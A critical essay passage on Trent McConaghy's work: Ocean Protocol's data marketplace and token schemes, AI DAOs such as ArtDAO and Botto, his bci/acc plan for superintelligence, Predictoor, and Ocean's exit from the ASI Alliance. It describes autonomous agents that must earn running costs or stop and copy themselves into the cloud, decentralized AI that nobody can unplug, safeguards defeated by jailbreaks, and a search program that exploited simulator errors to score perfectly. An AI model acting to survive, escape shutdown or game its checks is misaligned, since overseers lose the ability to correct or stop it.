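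The other big change in the fourth version was the data NFT. The white paper compares it to a music studio's master tape, with datatokens as the CDs. Whoever holds the data NFT holds the underlying rights, can issue datatokens, and can sell both the rights and that ability by transferring the NFT. Unchained summed up Ocean in 2023 as "NFTs meeting data".

Comparing data to music overstates how well copyright protects data. McConaghy told Epicenter in 2020 that people who work to generate data own the copyright in it, which is known as the "sweat of the brow" argument. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1991 in *Feist v. Rural*, a case about a telephone directory, because facts aren't original works however much effort goes into collecting them. A creative selection or arrangement of facts can still be copyrighted, and the European Union gives people who invest in databases a separate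 right. But a data NFT for a file of raw temperature readings might give its holder few rights that a court would enforce.

For stakers, Ocean replaced the pools with veOCEAN, a token holders can't sell or transfer. Stakers get 1 veOCEAN for each OCEAN they lock up for four years, or 0.25 if they lock it up for one year. They allocate their veOCEAN to data sets they expect to sell well, and Ocean's reward programme, data farming, pays them in OCEAN.

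In the white paper's initial formula for data farming, a person's weekly reward depended on their stake in a data set multiplied by the number of times buyers used it that week. If two people each staked 1,000 OCEAN, and one data set had five uses while the other had one, the first person would get five-sixths of the reward. The formula was a better test of quality than pool size because it counted use. But a publisher could buy their own data set, get most of the payment back, and collect a larger reward for the extra sale. The white paper anticipated gaming of some kind and had the programme's managers adjust the formula every week.

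Ocean Protocol's *Data Farming* lists a weekly reward budget of 300,000 OCEAN, half of it for people who only locked up their tokens. Ocean Protocol's *Volume DF* recommends the feeds of Predictoor, Ocean's price prediction service, as "a good bet" for earning the other half. A later page, Ocean Protocol's *FAQ*, lists farming on Predictoor alone. The programme, which began as a way to attract all kinds of useful data, had by then narrowed to predictions of crypto prices.

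McConaghy's early 2023 conversation with Dutta was about newer uses for Ocean, including DeFi. After five years of building the marketplace's infrastructure, he told Wilser, "We haven't been able to build much AI stuff directly yet." He expected that to change now that the marketplace existed.

### What became of the market

In November 2020, three weeks after Ocean Market opened, McConaghy said it had about 10,000 weekly active users and 2 million OCEAN staked, which he valued at about €1 million. These figures were impressive for such a new marketplace, but neither measures data sales, and the later ratio of trading to use suggests that many of those users had come to speculate.

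He also wanted other organizations to open hundreds or thousands of marketplaces with Ocean's tools. One candidate was dexFreight, a logistics company working with about 10,000 trucking firms. It could sell the trucks' locations to investors, who were relying on satellite pictures, and use the same data to send out fewer half-empty trucks. Daimler's Mercedes-Benz business went further and built Acentrik, a data marketplace for companies. The white paper mentions Daimler among the marketplaces using Ocean's code. This is much closer to what Toyota originally asked for than the datatoken speculation was.

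How much data Ocean Market sells today is unclear, but the indirect signs are poor. According to Own Your Mind, an anonymous crypto ratings site, both veOCEAN and OceanDAO, the project's grant-making body, had ended by April 2026. The site put the market value of all OCEAN at about $26 million and reported that the Ocean Protocol Foundation now describes the token as having "no intended utility value". In 2020, people used OCEAN to buy data on Ocean Market, stake in its pools and vote in its DAO. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that Ocean had also left the ASI Alliance, its token merger with two other AI projects.

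The software has outlasted most of the token schemes. Own Your Mind lists new releases of Ocean's main programs in February and March 2026, and Ocean Protocol was still promoting compute-to-data on its Telegram channel in late 2025. Around the same time, it announced the results of a challenge in which 206 contributors labelled European Parliament speeches by topic, tone and ideology. The challenge organized people to make a new data set, which is useful but is a different business from running a market where people sell data they already have.

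At the end of the 2020 interview, Couture asked what success would look like. McConaghy hoped Ocean would become an ordinary part of the internet, which he thought would probably take decades. He also said it would be a sign of success if people were "making half of their income from data", whether personal data or other data they sold on the side.

Advertising revenue gives a rough idea of how far away that is. Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was a little over $200 in 2023, the last year for which its owner, Meta, published regional figures. If Facebook had given a typical American user all of that money, it would have covered about 1% of $20,000, which is half of a $40,000 income. Worldwide, Meta's revenue of about $200 billion in 2025 was less than $60 per daily user of its apps.

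Data could be worth more to other buyers than to advertisers, and someone with rare medical records or an unusual skill might earn far more than average. Most people's browsing and photos won't earn them anywhere near half a salary, however fair the marketplace is. Those who do earn that much will probably be producing data to order, as the Parliament labellers did, which is closer to a job than to the income from existing data that McConaghy had in mind.

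## From AI DAOs to brain-computer interfaces: his account of AI risk

In 2020 McConaghy hoped that people would earn an income from data. He had already worked out in 2016 how software could earn money and keep it, through what he called an AI DAO, a DAO run partly or wholly by AI. In his essays from that year, excerpted in *AI DAOs Part I II*, he wrote that an AI DAO differs from ordinary AI because it has resources and can gather more, and because people might be unable to control it once it is running. He predicted that "the first AI billionaire is coming." An AI agent in the game Minecraft can only get rich inside the game, but an AI DAO could spend its wealth in the real world.

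McConaghy suggested that the easiest way to start was for members of a DAO to hand their voting tokens to a program. The first program would approve everything, the next would vote at random, and later ones would work up to a neural network. Aragon's *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI* cites his essay when recommending AI voters today, because human members are often too busy to vote and proposals stall. His other designs put the AI at the centre of the smart contract, or used many simple agents whose combined behaviour is intelligent.

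### A program that sells art

McConaghy's main example was ArtDAO. It makes a picture with an image generator, registers it on a blockchain through ascribe, and sells editions of it for cryptocurrency. ArtDAO keeps the money and makes more art. Running the generator on Ethereum would have cost too much, so ArtDAO would rent computers from Amazon or from a decentralized supplier such as Golem.

Epicenter's 2017 notes turn this modest business into AI's "financial dominance over humanity". The essays suggest how one might lead to the other. ArtDAO pays no wages or dividends, so it can reinvest everything it earns in computing and better generators. It can then move into logos, music, films and other goods. The steps need very different amounts of AI:

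| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Make a picture | An image generator |
| Register the picture and put it on sale | An ordinary program |
| Receive and keep the money | A wallet |
| Rent computers | A wallet, and a supplier who accepts its payments |
| Learn what buyers want | AI that learns from sales, or people who choose for it |
| Move into other trades | AI that can plan and do unfamiliar work |
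| Outgrow human businesses | The same, and a lasting advantage over competitors |

Dominance depends on the last two steps, because the art market is too small to produce it. Worldwide art sales were roughly $57 billion in 2024, about a sixth of the revenue of Google's parent company. Anyone could also copy ArtDAO's code and start a rival, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

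McConaghy's warning about losing control is also less certain than it sounds. If the generator runs on Amazon's computers, Amazon can turn it off. The part on the blockchain depends on the people who run the network. In 2016 an attacker drained about a third of the money in The DAO, the investment fund McConaghy had used as his example for AI voters, and most of Ethereum's operators then switched to new software that reversed the theft. They might not agree to make a similar change against a program that had merely become rich, and a clever program would spread itself over several hosting companies. Such a program would be hard to stop, but probably not impossible.

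The closest thing to ArtDAO today is Botto, which has sold digital pictures online since 2021. Its creator, the German artist Mario Klingemann, told Fortune (2025) that by selling images it "makes money that keeps it alive". According to Artnet News' *A.I. Art Sensation Botto Rings in Its Third Year*, an algorithm writes prompts for two image generators, which produce thousands of pictures. A model of the DAO members' taste selects some of these, the members vote on them, and the winning picture goes on sale. The votes also improve the taste model. Botto therefore does most of what McConaghy described, but it relies on people to judge the pictures.

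The broadcaster KQ2 puts Botto's total sales at more than $6 million. Botto reported sales of $1.84 million for 2025, before marketplace fees, and at that rate it would take more than 500 years to reach $1 billion. McConaghy had already lowered his forecast by 2017, when the abstract of his talk *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, listed on PyVideo, mentioned "the first AI millionaires". Botto is arguably one of these, if its token holders are disregarded.

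In newer projects, the AI spends money itself. Bankless describes Automaton, an open-source agent that watches the balance of its crypto wallet and must earn its running costs or stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper by researchers from Singapore and Berkeley, gives the example of an agent that earns $5 from online work such as designing a poster, pays $0.75 for computing, and starts copies of itself in the cloud. This is very close to McConaghy's idea, and AI agents can now do much of the general work that ArtDAO would have needed in order to expand.

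*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) confirms that software already makes financial transactions with no human involved. But a wallet and a claim of autonomy don't prove that an AI is in charge. ABA Journal reported that an investor has sued the founders of Zerebro, a crypto project, accusing them of promoting fake AI.

### From manipulation to jobs to superintelligence

McConaghy wrote about AI DAOs in 2016 with more excitement than alarm. By his 2020 Epicenter interview, he was stressing the harm companies do when they use people's data to manipulate them. He treated the software as only a tool, and his remedy was to change who controlled the data.

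After ChatGPT came out, he talked more about ownership and work. In August 2023 he told Laura Shin that a blockchain could track where data came from, who owned it and how others might use it. Such records matter more when AI can turn people's writing and pictures into competing products. However, a licence on a blockchain can't reveal that a developer has trained a model without permission. Unchained's notes also list AI's effect on jobs and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

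He made a similar case on Outlier Ventures' podcast, probably later that year, since Predictoor was new then. Outlier Ventures' notes describe a basic income "funded by decentralizing infrastructure". Presumably networks with no shareholders would supply things like transport or computing and pay their surplus to the public. This would partly answer his 2016 question of how a government could tax a DAO that keeps all its earnings.

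But paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, while all the world's crypto tokens were worth a little over $1 trillion in August 2023. Networks as large as today's power and telephone companies might raise a useful part of the $4 trillion, but someone would first have to build them or buy out the owners of the existing companies.

McConaghy was already thinking about superintelligence by then. Jeff Wilser heard part of his theory while reporting an article published in September 2023, and gave him a whole episode of AI-Curious in March 2024. In *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*, Wilser (2024) asks whether a superintelligent AI would be benevolent or "want to crush us like ants". McConaghy had recently given a talk on the subject to a NASA group that studies existential risk. Also in March 2024, the Foresight Institute introduced its own interview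 with him and described part of his mission as ensuring "humanity's significance".

His concerns therefore overlapped more than a list of dates would show, and the hosts' interests surely affected which one each audience heard. His fear of losing control also dates back to 2016, but by 2024 he expected AI to surpass people in intelligence as well as wealth, and he had a plan for responding to it.

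### The argument for bci/acc

McConaghy calls the plan bci/acc, short for accelerating brain-computer interfaces, which are devices that pass signals between a brain and a computer. The name is a play on e/acc, a movement to advance AI as fast as possible.

In the slides for his talk *bci/acc*, McConaghy starts from market forces, which drive developers to use more and more computing power. He equates 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations per second, with one person. He argues that AI will match people at every task and then far exceed them. The figure is a poor guide to ability, because Nvidia announced a single chip in 2024 that reaches 20 petaflops at low precision. But his argument depends only on AI continuing to improve, which it has done very quickly since he gave the talk.

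He then rejects the other responses to superintelligence:

| Response | McConaghy's objection |
|---|---|
| Let AI take over, as the next stage of evolution | People want a role in the future |
| Put AI in a cage and unplug it if necessary | A smart AI will be decentralized, so nobody can unplug it |
| Build a fancier cage | People are gullible |
| Slow down until someone solves the problem | There are "no actual brakes" |
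| Speed up and let everyone have AI | AI still overtakes people |
| Get an AI to solve the problem | A clown emoji |
| Add safeguards to a finished AI | "Endless jailbreaks", or ways round the safeguards |
| Align the AI while growing it | It may be impossible with something 1,000 times smarter than us, so "Start with 1x" |

His doctoral research supports the objection to adding safeguards afterwards. On Mindplex Podcast, he recalled designing analog circuits with evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly varies its best designs. The program exploited errors in the circuit simulator, producing designs that scored perfectly but were "complete garbage". Whenever he added a rule to prevent this, the program found a way around it.

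He eventually limited the search to about 30 textbook building blocks and rules for combining them. These could form around 100,000 circuits, all valid. This is a good argument for building safety in from the start, but doing so is much harder for superintelligence because no textbook lists the parts of good behaviour.

McConaghy is too quick to dismiss slowing down AI development. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies, including TSMC, a customer of his former company Solido. Governments could restrict that supply if they agreed to.

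"Start with 1x" seems to mean starting with a mind about as intelligent as a human, and an actual human is the obvious choice. McConaghy therefore wants people to move to a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware on which their minds could keep up with AI.

He expects them to get there through products they would buy anyway. The first are smart glasses, eye-tracking headsets and headphones that read brain signals. One possible use is silent messaging, in which someone thinks a message and a friend reads it on their glasses. Another is perfect memory, in which glasses record what the wearer sees and replay it on request.

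McConaghy estimates that a silicon "co-brain" could offer over 100 times the storage and computing power of a biological brain, but most of this would go unused because the connection between the two is narrow. Implants or optogenetics, which controls nerve cells with light, could widen the connection, though both are somewhat invasive. He thinks either Western governments will allow them in healthy people because of the danger from AI, or "hungry smaller nations" will do so first. He also accuses regulators of giving 95% of their attention to small risks, such as the safety of a device for one ailment, and 5% to the existential risk to everyone.

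As the connection improves, the silicon part becomes as powerful as the biological part and then far more so. McConaghy insists that "it's all still you", just as a bicycle becomes part of its rider. Eventually the person moves entirely onto silicon, which Wilser's notes suggest someone might do at 94.

### Would people still be in charge?

One objection is that bandwidth, the amount of information the connection carries per second, is the wrong thing to improve. A commenter on the forum post *We have to Upgrade* argues that people are held back more by how fast they think, and that a helpful AI would understand them very well through speech. Paradromics, which develops brain implants, puts human output at 10 to 50 bits per second. A hundredfold increase would bring that to at most 5,000, less than a tenth of the speed of a late-1990s modem. The company still wants high-resolution implants,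 partly because they could give people full control of a body.

McConaghy's answer, in effect, is that the silicon part will do more and more of the thinking. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how far this would have to go. Suppose a share b of each task stays in the brain, and silicon does the rest s times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b) / s)

If a tenth of a task stays in the brain and silicon does the rest 1,000 times faster, the person completes the whole task only about 9.9 times faster. Wilser's notes describe people who would be "1,000 times smarter". Speed isn't the same as intelligence, but a speed-up close to a thousandfold would require the brain's share to fall well below a thousandth.

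This is a serious problem for bci/acc. A person has to approve every important decision to be meaningfully in charge, but will then be too slow to compete with AI. The comparison with a bicycle doesn't help, because the rider still decides where to go. McConaghy could reply that the silicon part will have grown up with the person and share their memories and values. That might be true, but its values would have to stay the same as it became 1,000 times smarter, which is the problem he thought might be insoluble for AI.

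Another difficulty is that brain-computer interfaces will probably arrive later than the AI they depend on. In 2016, researchers at EPFL in Switzerland enabled a paralysed monkey to walk by decoding its brain activity and stimulating its nerves. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) attributes this breakthrough to machine learning and credits AI with a growing share of the advances since then. Better AI should therefore lead to better interfaces, which helps McConaghy's case, but implants also need surgery and long trials. He is right that consumers will push companies to improve glasses and headsets, but these do little to widen the connection with the brain.

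Brain-computer interfaces could also make people easier to control. The same essay from MIT warns that people could lose "sovereignty over the mind", and the forum commenter thinks it unwise to let an untrusted AI read from and write to human brains. McConaghy proposes decentralized storage and computing, with the slogan "Not your keys, not your thoughts".

Private keys could stop a company from reading someone's stored memories, but they wouldn't help if the AI connected to the brain were untrustworthy. People also lose keys, as McConaghy did with his first Bitcoin, and losing one's memories would be much worse. A shorter version of the talk, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, leaves out blockchains, his main protection against this kind of control.

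### Predictoor and the ASI Alliance

Later in 2024, McConaghy was promoting a project to build superintelligence. In March, SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean had formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. According to The Block, holders of OCEAN or SingularityNET's token could exchange it at a fixed rate for Fetch.ai's token, FET, which the alliance rebranded as ASI. The three projects each kept control of their own affairs.

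McConaghy and SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel discussed the alliance on Mindplex Podcast that October. McConaghy focused on Predictoor, which he explained with a story from his childhood on a farm. At seeding and harvest time, his father made everyone keep quiet for the hourly weather report, because a wrong forecast could leave the tractors stuck in mud. Unlike the weather forecaster, Predictoor's forecasters incur a loss when they are wrong.

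Every five minutes, people's bots on Predictoor predict whether the price of Bitcoin or another leading token will rise or fall, and stake money on their answer. Predictoor combines the stakes into a forecast and sells it to traders. Bots that were right earn money, and the others are "slashed", meaning they lose money from their stake.

Suppose the bots stake $600 on a rise and $400 on a fall, making the combined forecast a 60% chance of a rise. Suppose too that the winners share the losers' stakes in proportion to their own. A bot that thinks the chance of a rise is p can expect this profit on each extra dollar it stakes on a rise, ignoring fees, income from traders and its own effect on the odds:

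expected profit = p / 0.6 − 1

On average, the bot makes about 17 cents if p is 0.7 and loses about 17 cents if p is 0.5. Bots with good information therefore have an incentive to correct the combined forecast, while bad forecasters gradually run out of money.

McConaghy said Predictoor had about $100 million in monthly volume a year after its launch. That figure doesn't show how many traders found the forecasts worth buying. A 30-day month has 8,640 five-minute rounds, so if the volume counts stakes and bots stake the same money again in each round, about $12,000 would be enough to produce it. Ocean's reward programme also paid people to take part.

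He had much larger plans. He called prediction "the essence of intelligence" and pointed out that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. He borrowed an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which an AI reaches the end of a detective novel and can predict who committed the murder only if it has understood the clues. He also imagined a single model that could make seven weather forecasts for each of the planet's 500 million square kilometres, or 3.5 billion in all, and said it would be superintelligent "in its own way".

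The example of the novel is convincing because text covers almost everything people know and do. Five-minute changes in crypto prices contain far less to learn from. Predictoor also collects the bots' predictions but not their models, so the network doesn't gain the knowledge behind a good forecast. McConaghy thought a market for predictions would encourage people to build and share the rest, but they might just as easily keep it secret.

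Goertzel suggested that AI systems could use Predictoor to make decisions, such as whether to consult a search engine or a language model. McConaghy imagined 20 bots answering within three seconds and staking anything from ten cents to $20. He said he "hadn't actually zoomed in on that before". Yet his 2016 essays include a version of ArtDAO that chooses its image generator by having a market bet on which one would earn the most.

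Decisions are harder to score than price predictions. Everyone can see whether Bitcoin went up, but if an AI uses a search engine instead of a language model, nobody learns how well the language model would have done. McConaghy suggested paying the bots that recommended the chosen tool if it helped, and slashing the stakes of the rest. This could punish a bot for recommending a better tool, so bots would learn to recommend whatever they expected the others to choose.

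The robot host, Desdemona, asked McConaghy about bci/acc, but Goertzel wanted to start with Predictoor and they never returned to her question. So they didn't discuss why someone who feared superintelligence would help build it. The best defence of doing so is that somebody will build it anyway, and many systems with different owners would be safer than one. In his slides, McConaghy does predict a future with many "Sovereign General Intelligences", some of them originally human.

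But McConaghy had already rejected the idea of speeding up AI development and giving everyone access, because he thought AI would still overtake people. He had also warned that nobody could unplug a decentralized AI, and Goertzel wanted a network with no central owner or controller. Predictoor's price forecasts are fairly harmless, but if the alliance had achieved its larger aim, it would have made the danger McConaghy described harder to contain.

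### Ocean leaves the alliance

Ocean left on 9 October 2025. The Block reported that Ocean wanted independent funding and control over its token, and planned to use part of the profits from spin-off companies to buy and destroy OCEAN. By then, holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN into FET. According to Forkast, Ocean blamed pressure from Fetch.ai. Forkast also describes the members' difficulty combining very different technologies.

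On 4 November, Fetch.ai and three token holders sued Ocean and its founders, including McConaghy, in a New York federal court. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* reports their allegations that Ocean had promised to keep hundreds of millions of OCEAN for community rewards, but moved OceanDAO's assets to a Cayman Islands company in June 2025. They also allege that Ocean then converted 661 million OCEAN into 286 million FET and sold about 263 million of the FET, which lowered the price for everyone else. If these figures are right, this pool supplied more than half of all the OCEAN that holders converted.

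Ocean's lawyer called the case "a very strange lawsuit" designed for social media and said Ocean would fight it. In February 2026, the founders argued that the court had no jurisdiction over defendants in Germany and Romania or over a decentralized organization, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*.

The dispute is partly about whether OceanDAO was really a DAO. The plaintiffs say Ocean had called it "fully decentralized and autonomous", with smart contracts paying out the rewards. McConaghy's slides call any smart contract without governance sovereign. The central allegation can be true only if a few people could move OceanDAO's tokens, in which case OceanDAO wasn't sovereign in this sense.

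### The 2025 interviews

McConaghy gave both of his main 2025 interviews before Ocean left. Unlearn Podcast released one of them, *Brain-Computer Interface, Nature 2.0, and Multipolar Future of AI*, in March. According to its chapter list, more than 22 minutes are about living alongside AI, but the chapter on brain-computer interfaces lasts only two and a half.

In August he discussed bci/acc, Ocean and the alliance on Audio Tokens. The host, Lukas, introduced bci/acc as a way for people to increase their own intelligence "as stronger AI becomes available", and AI Podcast Picks called merging with AI a plausible way to avoid a takeover. Lukas's wording shows the timing problem, because the stronger AI will have a head start if people can only improve themselves once it exists.
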